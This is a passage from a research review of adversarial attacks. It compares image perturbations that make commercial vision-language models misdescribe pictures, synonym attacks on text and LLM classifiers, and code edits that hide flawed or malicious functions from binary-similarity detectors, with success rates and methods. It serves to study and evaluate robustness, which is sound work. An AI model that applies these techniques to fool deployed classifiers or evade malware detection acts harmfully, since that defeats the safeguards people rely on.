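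Hiding the original person was much easier. At 8/255, the models failed to name that person in 84% to 96% of cases. A tight similarity constraint can therefore stop an attacker from choosing the new answer without stopping them from removing the original one.

### Why extra steps stop helping

In the FRA-Attack test, each step could change a pixel value by 1/255, so 50 steps were more than enough to reach the limit of 16/255. The rise in success rate from 29.0% to 60.0% between 50 and 300 steps therefore came from finding more effective changes within the same limit. The next 200 steps added 2.3 points, or 7 successes in 300 attempts. Repeated runs of the attack differ by 2 to 3 points, so this gain may be due to chance.

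In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came in the first 10,000 steps. Going from 15,000 to 20,000 steps added at most 2 to 3 points on any model. Llama 4 Maverick kept getting somewhat easier to fool as the steps increased, but success against Gemini 3.1 Pro peaked at 10,000 steps and then fell slightly.

Gains levelled off at about 300 steps for FRA-Attack and within 100 steps for the untargeted attack of Zhang, Bai and colleagues. The two attacks use different step rules and random image changes, so these counts are not directly comparable.

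Gains stop or reverse because the attack overfits to the surrogates, as attacks on image classifiers do. Once it has used most of the features that the encoders share, further progress comes increasingly from features specific to the surrogates.

Under a fixed budget, pixel changes that exploit the surrogate's quirks can replace changes that exploit features both models share. Suppose raising a pixel value by 16/255 brings both the surrogate's and the closed model's embeddings closer to the target. Later, as the rest of the image changes, lowering that value may bring the surrogate's embedding slightly closer. The attack then lowers it, even if this undoes the progress on the closed model.

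Li and colleagues found that matching the whole altered image to the whole target, without cropping, gave the highest similarity on the surrogate models but the least success on commercial models. Using random crops gave lower similarity on the surrogates but more success on the commercial models.

FRA-Attack tries to remove patterns specific to the surrogate model from the gradient before each step. It splits the gradient into patterns of different fineness and multiplies each by (1 − d)^p, where d runs from 0 for an even change across the image to 1 for the finest pattern. The average success rate over six models was 62.8% without this filter and 69.0% with p = 1.5. The rate was only 53.5% with p = 3, presumably because the stronger filter also removed patterns that would have transferred.

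Momentum raised the success rate from 38.0% to 60.0% in a test on the three commercial models used for the sweeps. Using several surrogate encoders also helped. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the three encoders with one, success at 16/255 was only 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Open models attacked through their own encoders

An attacker who has a model's own encoder doesn't need a surrogate. In August 2026, Zini, Addad and Kapusta tested this on four open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with target photographs and ran 50 steps on each model's encoder. A separate language model judged whether the new description matched the target.

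Their budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 of the pixel range correspond to about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255. The targeted success rates, averaged over four runs, were:

| Model | 13/255 | 26/255 | 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, even at the smallest budget.

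Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks, but a weak attack is at least as likely an explanation. Small changes almost always made the model give a wrong description, so its encoder is not stable. White-box attacks on an ordinary ImageNet classifier can force a chosen label almost every time with a budget of about 5/255, a tenth of the largest budget in this study. The success rate stayed flat over this wide range of budgets, which suggests that the attack did not take advantage of the larger ones.

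The search method may explain the low success rate. The paper describes it as iterative FGSM, which changes each pixel value by a fixed amount at each step. But the published algorithm changes each value in proportion to the gradient, so small gradients could leave much of the budget unused after 50 steps. Matching the encoder's output may also not be enough to control what the language model writes. Either way, the 2% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and it is weak evidence of how well Phi-3.5-Vision would resist a stronger attack.

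### Results for one generation of models may not hold for the next

Each company's newer models can be easier or harder to attack than its older ones. Yuan and colleagues reran M-Attack on models from 2026. The table compares their results with the original ones, using 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3 in both cases:

| Company | Original test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 86.8% | GPT-5.4: 55.4% |
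| Google | Gemini 2.0: 76.3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 67.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 19.4% | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.5% |

The rerun added momentum and may have used different image pairs, so small differences in the results mean little. But the success rate against Anthropic's models quadrupled, while the rate against OpenAI's fell by about a third. The 2026 figures therefore can't replace tests of later models.

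### Whether people would notice a change of 16/255

Researchers disagree about how visible these perturbations are. Yuan and colleagues use 16/255 as their standard budget for images meant to look identical to the originals, and treat only 32/255 as far above the usual limit. Zini and colleagues call an example at about 13/255 visually indistinguishable from the original. But Zhang and colleagues report that attacks on CLIP tend to leave visible features even at 4/255 or 8/255, especially in high-resolution images.

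Li and colleagues present their images at 16/255 as harder to notice than those of earlier attacks. Their evidence includes the average change per pixel value, which was about 8/255 for M-Attack and between 9/255 and 16/255 for the others. The smaller average is an improvement, but it doesn't show that people would miss the change, because pixel norms are a poor guide to what people see.

In Xu and colleagues' test, people usually picked out the altered photograph even when the pixel attack was limited to about 5/255, which supports the more cautious view. An attentive viewer with both pictures would probably do even better at 16/255.

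Making the perturbation fainter may also make it less likely to transfer to other models. If it transfers because it contains features of the target, some of those features make it both noticeable and effective. Zhang and colleagues think that strong transfer inherently needs larger changes, but they expect that choosing a better target image or adding a penalty for visible changes could make the changes somewhat smaller.

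In ordinary use, people rarely have the original image to compare with the altered one, and an attacker spreading a false claim needs to fool only some of them. A budget of 16/255 may be tight enough for a picture that people glance at on a phone. If the altered image has to pass careful inspection, FRA-Attack's much lower success rates at 4/255 and 8/255 are more relevant.

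## Synonym attacks on text classifiers under loose and strict rules

The usual way to fool a text classifier is to replace some words with synonyms. To keep the meaning the same, most of these attacks require a minimum embedding similarity between the original and altered texts. Much of their reported success depends on how high researchers set that minimum.

### How TextFooler picks its replacements

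Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack of this kind. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out common words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the top-ranked word, list the 50 words with the most similar embeddings. Discard any below a minimum similarity or with a different part of speech.
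3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the embedding of the surrounding text changes too much.
4. Query the classifier with the candidates that are left. If any of them changes the label, keep the one whose text is most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that "a dull and lifeless film" is a negative review. Replacing "dull" with "drab" might lower this to 65%, and also replacing "lifeless" with "inert" might lower it to 45%, which flips the label. A constraint that allows only one replacement would stop this attack.

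TextFooler goes through its ranked list of words once and never restores an original word, so each replacement tends to move the text further from the original. When Jin and colleagues compared averages across datasets and classifiers, the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in similarity scores. Unlike minimum-norm attacks on images, TextFooler has no later phase that shrinks a successful perturbation.

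One target was BERT, a 2018 language model trained further as a classifier. On one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or about three words in a typical review. Without the sentence check in step 3, accuracy fell to 6.2% and the attack changed only 14.8% of the words. The looser rule let the attack choose more damaging replacements, so it needed fewer of them.

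The rules in the released code differed from those in the paper. According to TextAttack, an open-source toolkit that reproduces published attacks, the minimum similarity for single words was 0.5 instead of the stated 0.7. The sentence check was stricter than its nominal setting because the code mistakenly left out a division by π, so one replacement could turn the embedding by at most 0.5 radians (29 degrees) instead of 90 degrees.

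However, the check compares each version with the previous one, so small changes can add up. Three replacements close together could rotate the embedding by up to 86 degrees without breaking the rule.

### What readers thought of the results

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether texts altered by TextFooler and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, still meant the same thing. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones. For each attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 successful examples and asked ten people per example how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

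When people rated how well the altered text kept the original meaning, TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Morris and colleagues had set the threshold at 4, where people on average agree that the meaning is the same. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown a mix of original film reviews and ones altered by TextFooler correctly told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

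Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings, averaging 0.91 out of 1 for similarity on film reviews. They asked people whether the original and altered texts were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

### Success under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a strict version of TextFooler with the same search method. They raised the minimum similarity for single words to 0.9, set a minimum of 0.98 for sentence embeddings, and rejected any replacement that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect.

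Both similarity thresholds in the strict version are based on human ratings. Raters judged examples generated at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and the threshold was set at 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. The strict version also uses a different model to compute the sentence embeddings, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's threshold.

The table shows success against BERT, as a share of the texts it had classified correctly:

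| Dataset | Task | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | The same, with more varied text | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review datasets, the average meaning rating rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. People could still pick out altered film reviews 58.8% of the time.

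Examples from the paper show what the strict rules removed. In one review, the loose attack changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while the strict attack changed them to "clever traits". Both versions fooled BERT. In another review, the loose attack replaced "powerful enough" with "pompous enough" in a description of a story that leaves the screen sizzling, and BERT changed its answer from positive to negative. This counts as a success under the loose rules, although many readers would agree with BERT's new answer. The strict attack found no way to alter that review.

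To find out which rule did most of the work, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time from the strict attack:

| Rule removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

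The paper gives the MNLI baseline as 14.3% here and 14.8% in its main results. The minimum similarity for single words mattered most on every dataset. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than under the loose rules, which still required a word similarity of at least 0.5. The grammar check lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset, so most of the replacements it would have blocked must already have failed another rule or been easy to swap for a grammatical alternative.

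### Looser rules compared with better search

A new attack may succeed more often than an old one because it searches better or because it follows looser rules. Jin and colleagues reported 95.8% success for TextFooler on SNLI, against 70.0% for GeneticAttack. But TextFooler accepted words with a similarity of 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75, so the comparison could not show whether the search method or the looser rule explained the higher success rate.

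Morris and colleagues separated the effect of the search method from that of the rules by running both search methods under both the loose and strict rules on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews. TextFooler's search is greedy, so it picks the best replacement for each word and does not change it later.

| Search method | Success, loose rules | Queries, loose rules | Success, strict rules | Queries, strict rules |
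|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 91.1% | 77 | 10.6% | 27 |
| Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Loosening the rules raised success by 80.5 percentage points with greedy search and 83.0 points with genetic search. Switching from greedy to genetic search added only 3.9 points under the loose rules, using 42 times as many queries, and 1.4 points under the strict rules, using 164 times as many. The 1.4-point gain is about a dozen reviews, so some of it may be due to chance. GeneticAttack had the better search method, but TextFooler's published success rate was higher because its rules were looser.

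The 91.1% in this table is higher than the 86.6% in the main results for the same dataset and rules. The lower figure matches the accuracies Jin and colleagues published, since (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0 = 86.6%. Morris and colleagues rebuilt the attack in TextAttack for the two-by-two comparison, which probably explains the difference. With the lower figure, the gap between loose and strict rules would still be 76 points.

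Even under a loose constraint, an attack can have a low success rate if its search is poor. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random instead of by importance, while changing the same share of them, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on film reviews, a success rate of about 21% for the attack. Greedy search already finds most of the adversarial examples these rules allow, so a better search would add little, just as extra steps add little once an image attack has levelled off. Both methods only replace single words, though, and an attack that rewrites whole sentences might find adversarial examples that they can't.

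### When the similarity score is wrong

The model that computes an automatic similarity score can itself make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side. The attack changed the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts".

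The new answer is correct, but the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses for its sentence check, gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93. So an attack with a threshold of 0.9 would count the new answer as the classifier's error. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples because they fool the model that enforces the constraint.

Morris measured how easily similarity models miss changes in meaning by attacking the models themselves. The attack replaced at least three words with their antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. A second attack used synonyms to fool ordinary classifiers under the same threshold. Morris repeated both attacks at many thresholds and plotted one success rate against the other. With a good similarity model, many synonym attacks succeed at thresholds where few antonym attacks do.

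The area under this curve, rescaled from 0 to 1, measures how well the similarity model separates the two. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine classifiers. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's embeddings, scored lower on all nine, between 0.29 and 0.59.

At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples in the literature are genuine errors by the classifier. The inference is weak, because the two attacks searched for different things and nobody checked whether the synonym replacements had kept the meaning. A word often has several senses, and a synonym for one sense can be wrong for another. Jin and colleagues found such a case in their own results, where the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows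 ransom money.

### Correcting the success rate by hand

A more direct check is to ask people about the successes. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, did this with up to 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. Five annotators rated each pair from 1 to 4 for similar meaning, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as preserved. Their figures follow

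human-corrected success rate = measured success rate × share of successes that preserve the meaning.

On one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler had a measured success rate of 96.4% against RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. People accepted 43 of the 100 sampled examples, so the corrected rate was 0.43 × 96.4% = 41.5%. On the longer Yelp reviews, they accepted 8 in 100, and the correction lowered the rate from 90.5% to 7.2%.

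Similarity models can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings. The Universal Sentence Encoder, for example, gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Herel and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. Many learn to predict words from their context, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts.

Their alternative, the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE), averages the embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including sentiment. It scored the same pair at 0.63. With SPE as the sentence check, the loose and strict attacks gave these results:

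| Dataset | Loose, measured | Loose, corrected | Strict, measured | Strict, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 68.3% | 30.7% | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Hate speech tweets | 65.6% | 45.9% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 89.0% | 61.4% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 87.4% | 36.7% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The correction narrows the gap in success rate between loose and strict rules, from 76 points to 50 on film reviews. About a third of the original gap there therefore came from examples that should not have counted as successes. The rest came from examples that people accepted but the strict rules prevented, so a low success rate under strict rules understates how often synonyms can fool these classifiers.

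The corrected rates depend on the cutoff applied to annotators' ratings. Herel and colleagues told annotators to ignore typos and grammatical problems and set the cutoff at the midpoint of the scale, while Morris and colleagues required an average rating of "agree". A stricter cutoff would lower the corrected rates, probably most for attacks with loose constraints.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

BERT and RoBERTa are now old models, but newer studies still find that looser constraints and larger changes tend to cause more errors. These studies also have some of the same measurement problems as earlier ones. The relative effects of the search method and the constraint are less clear for current language models than they were for BERT.

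Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tested a new genetic attack. In its best case, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an earlier attack, BAE, reduced it to 27.6%. But the new attack changed just under twice as many words, set no minimum similarity and had no part-of-speech rule. Its advantage may come from better search, looser rules or both. Morris and colleagues had warned about confusing these two effects six years earlier. Singh and colleagues also found that the search stopped improving after 20 generations.

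In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, abuse and false news. The models were given only instructions, with no training for these tasks. An older attack, which makes typos, synonym replacements and paraphrases according to fixed instructions, succeeded on at most about 1% of texts, even after the researchers switched off its similarity filters. A new attack, in which a language model adapts its rewrites to the classifier's responses, succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o, depending on the task.

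The older attack hardly ever fooled these models, even under loose rules. The new attack fooled them far more often even though it had to pass a similarity check, which suggests that guided search matters more against large language models than it did against BERT. But the new attack could also rewrite whole sentences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of guided search.

Sultana and colleagues also varied the constraint, using a language model to score similarity from 1 to 10. Raising the minimum score from 5 to 7 lowered the success rate in five of eight tests, by up to 22 points. The rate didn't change in one test and rose by two or three points in the other two, which they attribute to variation between runs. Even a minimum of 7 may be fairly loose, since a manual inspection showed that many rewrites of abusive messages had become less aggressive. A classifier may be right to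 accept a softened message, so these success rates need the same human correction as TextFooler's.

Standard similarity scores are a poor substitute for that correction. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project "a complete success" with one calling it "a complete failure". BERTScore rated them 0.96 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave them the lowest possible score. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which used TextFooler and a similar attack on language models that review scientific papers, relies on BERTScores above 0.98 to show that the altered papers kept their meaning, which is weak evidence when opposites can score 0.96. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the meaning of the sentence, and therefore restricts its own attacks to changes of single characters.

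*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) accepts a rewrite only if it passes a similarity threshold, keeps the core claim and is coherent. Checking the claim separately could catch a swap such as "success" for "failure" that a similarity score misses. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) replaces words one at a time, as TextFooler does, and stops when the similarity falls below a minimum, because the altered texts otherwise drifted too far from the originals.

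The effect of larger changes is easier to see when the changes are made without searching for ones that fool the classifier. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), classifiers of medical papers became less accurate as the share of replaced terms rose from 30% to 50% and then 100%. At 30% synonym replacement, ordinary and specially trained classifiers sometimes performed about equally well. The specially trained ones held up better at 100%, so a test with only mild changes would have missed much of their advantage.

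*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added random typing errors at a rate of 10% to questions for GPT-5.4, with 100 questions per test. Keyboard errors lowered accuracy from 88% to 77% on yes/no questions and from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physical tasks. Swapping letters lowered it by only 1 and 7 points, respectively. When the model reasoned before answering, keyboard errors lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points across the tests, compared with 11 in standard mode. An attacker who chose where to put the errors could do more damage than random errors do.

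Meaning-preserving edits can also change a current model's answer to a multiple-choice question. *perturber* (2026) reports several cases in which an edit that a user could make by accident turned a right answer into a wrong one, although a separate language model judged the two questions equivalent. If that judgment was correct, these cases show that such errors exist, but not how common they are.

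The judge's accuracy matters most when an attack replaces words with synonyms. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), replacing words in students' answers with synonyms reduced the reliability of a language model's marks more than typos or scanning errors did. In two cases the paper examined, the model marked an altered answer wrong after the replacement had changed its meaning or broken its grammar.

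## Programs edited to fool code-similarity models

Different compilers and settings can turn the same source code into very different machine instructions, so comparing two compiled functions line by line is a poor way to tell whether they do the same job. A binary similarity model instead scores how alike the functions are, usually by converting each one into an embedding and comparing the embeddings. An analyst who knows of a flawed function can then look for copies of it in software whose source code is unavailable. *Understanding Binary Code Similarity for Real World Vulnerability Detection* applies this method to 60,000 firmware images (the built-in software of devices) from 200 vendors.

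An attacker can try to hide a flawed or malicious function by editing it so that a code-similarity model matches it to a harmless one. The edited function must still do its original job.

### Edits that keep the function working

Many edits change a program's instructions without changing what it does. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of two instructions that both set a register, a small storage slot in the processor, to 0. One copies in the number 0, and the other combines the register with itself in a way that always gives 0. An attacker can also reorder instructions that don't depend on each other, swap one register for another, or add a dead branch, which is code behind a condition that is never true.

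An edit such as adding dead instructions preserves a program's behaviour by design if it is made correctly, whereas a synonym may change a sentence's meaning. The similarity constraint therefore limits how many edits the attacker makes and how conspicuous they are. A function padded with thousands of dead instructions still works, but an analyst would probably notice the padding.

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, used only dead branches. They did not disguise the branches' false conditions, so a defender could undo the attack by removing dead code before running the model.

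### A score to reach and a limit on added code

The study used two thresholds that are easy to confuse. The first was a required similarity score. To succeed, a targeted attack had to make the model score the altered function and a chosen target function at least 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Capozzi and colleagues chose this value because truly similar pairs scored 0.79 on average and dissimilar pairs 0.37. The second was the similarity constraint, which limited how much code the attack could add to the original function. Raising the required score makes the attack harder without tightening the constraint.

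The attack targeted three models. Gemini (unrelated to Google's assistant) describes each block of a function by eight features, such as the number of arithmetic instructions. GMN (Graph Matching Network) counts 200 classes of instruction in each block and compares the two functions' control-flow graphs, which show how their blocks connect. SAFE takes a function as a sequence of instructions and does not use the graph.

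The main black-box attack, Spatial Greedy, uses only the model's score. At each step it tries every candidate instruction in every dead branch and usually keeps the insertion that raises the score most, but occasionally picks another to avoid getting stuck. It then updates its list of 400 candidates, keeping some that resemble the instructions that worked best and drawing the rest at random. It stops when the score passes 0.80 or it reaches the instruction limit.

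Capozzi and colleagues ran it on 500 random pairs of functions in four settings. Each cell gives the success rate over all pairs, followed by the average number of instructions added in the successful attacks:

| Instruction limit | Dead branches | Gemini | GMN | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 15.77% (12.2) | 31.13% (3.8) | 37.13% (10.5) |
| 30 | 10 | 22.55% (23.8) | 45.77% (15.7) | 51.89% (16.5) |
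| 45 | 15 | 26.55% (35.5) | 54.71% (22.8) | 58.08% (21.5) |
| 60 | 20 | 27.54% (44.0) | 59.68% (28.1) | 60.68% (25.2) |

Quadrupling both limits raised success by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.9. The gains shrank along the way, and the last 15 instructions and five branches added only one point on Gemini. (The 3.8 for GMN may be a misprint, since a simpler greedy attack averaged 8.3 in the same setting.)

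The number of branches and the amount of searching changed along with the instruction limit, so these four rows do not form a single success curve. With five branches and 400 candidates, each step takes 2,000 queries, for a total of up to 30,000. The loosest setting takes 8,000 queries per step, for a total of up to 480,000.

Between the last two rows, the attack on Gemini succeeded on only about five more pairs. Even if each of those had used all 60 instructions, the average size would have risen from 35.5 to about 36.4, but it rose to 44.0. The extra branches must therefore have changed how many instructions the attack used on other pairs, or which pairs it succeeded on.

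The untargeted attacks, which had to lower a function's similarity to its original from 1 to 0.5 or less, also depended on the branches. On SAFE, going from the second setting to the fourth raised success from 80.83% to 90.62%, while the average size fell from 7.7 instructions to 7.6. If the higher instruction limit alone had produced the new successes, each would have needed more than 30 instructions, and the average would have exceeded 10.

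Untargeted attacks were easier than targeted ones on all three models. In the loosest setting, they succeeded on 53.89% of functions for Gemini, 91.62% for GMN and 90.62% for SAFE, with 4 to 11 added instructions on average. *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap across eight models with four kinds of edit. The attack succeeded 57.06% of the time when targeted and 95.81% when untargeted.

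### The gradient-guided attack

The 2023 study also tested a white-box attack, which uses the model's gradients to choose what to put in the dead branches. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the model's loss and the size of the change. Gradient steps produce continuous values, so the result may be 2.4 arithmetic instructions or an embedding that matches no real instruction. The attack therefore rounds to the nearest whole number of instructions or the nearest real instruction.

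This attack had a limit on branches but no fixed limit on instructions. On the same random pairs, its targeted success rates and average sizes were:

| Dead branches | Gemini | GMN | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.35% (54) | 34.73% (213) | 11.57% (19) |
| 10 | 29.94% (87) | 38.32% (351) | 18.96% (32) |
| 15 | 30.94% (112) | 34.93% (439) | 20.36% (38) |
| 20 | 31.60% (134) | 35.33% (461) | 21.76% (39) |

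On GMN, the attack's success rate peaked at ten branches and then fell, even as the attack added over 100 more instructions. The black-box attack did much better on GMN, adding an average of 28 instructions.

Rounding was probably the main obstacle. When Capozzi and colleagues dropped the requirement that the result correspond to real instructions, targeted success rose to between 86.03% and 99.81%. The attack could easily find numbers that fooled the models, but it often couldn't find a working program that produced such numbers.

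The attack ran for up to 20,000 iterations on Gemini and up to 1,000 on the other two models. Capozzi and colleagues chose these limits to give the attack time to converge. The table varies only the branches, so it can't show how much of the success came from the later iterations.

Whether an iteration can change the number of instructions depends on the method. Against Gemini and GMN, an iteration adjusts the number of instructions of each type, so the total can rise or fall. Against SAFE, each dead branch starts with four instructions and the iterations swap them for others, so a longer run can improve the choice of instructions without adding any.

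### Why steps and size are tied together

Each step of Spatial Greedy adds one instruction and never removes any. After 20 steps the function is 20 instructions longer, so a limit on steps is also a limit on size. An image attack can keep improving its perturbation after reaching its size limit, because projection keeps the perturbation within that limit. A purely additive attack has to stop at the limit, because every step makes the change larger.

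An attacker can still test more candidates at each step without adding more code. Capozzi and colleagues compared lists of 110 and 400 candidates, and the longer list gave consistently better results.

Three changes to the method can separate the number of steps from the size:

- Replacement exchanges an inserted instruction for a better one, which leaves the number of added instructions the same.
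- Removal deletes edits that are no longer needed. Suppose inserting A, B and C raises a score from 0.60 to 0.68, 0.74 and finally 0.85. If B and C alone would give 0.81, deleting A leaves a successful attack with two added instructions instead of three.
- Early stopping ends the attack at its first success. A pair that succeeds after 12 steps stays at 12 added instructions whether the limit is 15 or 60.

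With early stopping, size does not depend directly on the step limit, but it still depends on the number of steps taken. Raising the limit gives more steps only to the pairs that have not yet succeeded. Any that then succeed have taken the most steps, so they can raise the average size among successes even if no earlier success gets larger.

### Newer attacks on compiled code

Uhm and colleagues tested the instruction limit more cleanly, because they always added code in the same place. Their attack puts dead code at the start of a function, behind a jump that skips it. At each step, it draws 20 instructions typical of the target function and appends the one that raises the similarity score most. It stops once the model classifies the two functions as similar. They attacked BinShot, a similarity model based on a BERT-type language model, using ten target functions and 10,366 functions unlike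 them.

| Instruction limit | Average success over ten targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79.45% | 61.1% |
| 40 | 97.45% | 94.7% |
| 60 | 99.13% | 98.1% |
| 80 | 99.50% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 99.66% | 98.9% |

Success again rose with the limit and then levelled off, this time close to 100%. Successful attacks added only 14.75 instructions on average. Most functions crossed BinShot's threshold before the attack reached the looser limits.

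The number of added instructions is a poor measure for other kinds of edit. Uhm and colleagues also reordered the blocks inside functions, which adds essentially no code, without trying to find the most damaging order. BinShot recognised 97.2% of matching pairs before the reordering and 3.6% afterwards. Gemini, which uses the control-flow graph, fell only from 90.5% to 85.7%. Like a limit on a pixel norm, a limit on added instructions restricts only the changes it measures, so it would barely restrict reordering.

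*Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether choosing better places to edit can replace making more edits. The attack uses an explainer, a tool that estimates which parts of an input most affect a model's output, and edits the instructions that the explainer ranks highest. The attack can insert dead branches, split blocks, and reorder or replace instructions.

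They attacked 100 functions, pairing each with four compiled versions of a target. An attack counts as a success in the table if at least one version appeared among the model's five closest matches in a pool of 128 functions. The average number of inserted instructions is in brackets.

| Model | Met the goal before any attack | Earlier attack | Explainer-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41–42% | 78% (207) | 81% (209) |
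| jTrans | 49% | 82% (83) | 91% (104) |
| Gemini | 53% | 63% (336) | 67% (315) |
| GMN | 65–67% | 70% (110) | 79% (141) |

On Gemini, the new attack succeeded slightly more often while inserting fewer instructions, which supports the idea that better-placed edits can be more effective. On jTrans and GMN, it also inserted about a quarter more code, so the larger perturbation may explain part of the gain. The success rates look high partly because many functions met the goal without any edits. When the target had to appear in all four versions, success against SAFE was only 15%.

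Both attacks ran for at most 30 iterations but inserted far more than 30 instructions, because one iteration can make several edits and one edit can add several instructions. The original functions averaged about 570 instructions, so the attack on Gemini lengthened them by more than half. The edited functions may still have worked correctly, but an analyst would have had a good chance of noticing the extra code.

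Allowing more kinds of edit also loosens the constraint. *Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Kelpie that never queries the model. Kelpie reshapes a function's control-flow graph to match that of a target function, then adds instructions to make its mix of instructions resemble the target's. The attack succeeds if the model matches the edited function to the target and no longer to the original. Averaged over eight models, the success rate was about 15% with the graph edits alone, 19% with the instruction edits alone and 40% with both.

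GGSNN, a model that relies on the control-flow graph, was an exception. Attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time with the graph edits alone and 32% with both kinds of edit. An attacker who could query the model would have left out the second kind whenever it weakened the attack, but Kelpie applies both without checking.

### Edits to source code

Models that read source code can also be attacked with other edits, such as renaming a variable. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced Strike, which combines insertion with edits that add little or no code. A language model first proposes harmless extra lines, then different ways to write loops and conditions, and then new orders for independent statements. If none of these fools the target model, Strike renames variables and functions. It stops at the first success and otherwise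 keeps the best version found so far.

One test used clone detection, in which a model decides whether two pieces of source code do the same job. The success rates below cover only inputs that the models classified correctly before the code was altered, and are averaged over three models. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered code.

| Attack | Kinds of edit | Success | Similarity to the original |
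|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Structure and names | 35.50% | 96.80% |
| CODA | Structure and names | 24.55% | 94.05% |
| ITGen | Names | 20.65% | 95.54% |
| ALERT | Names | 17.85% | 96.45% |
| BeamAttack | Names | 14.16% | 98.36% |

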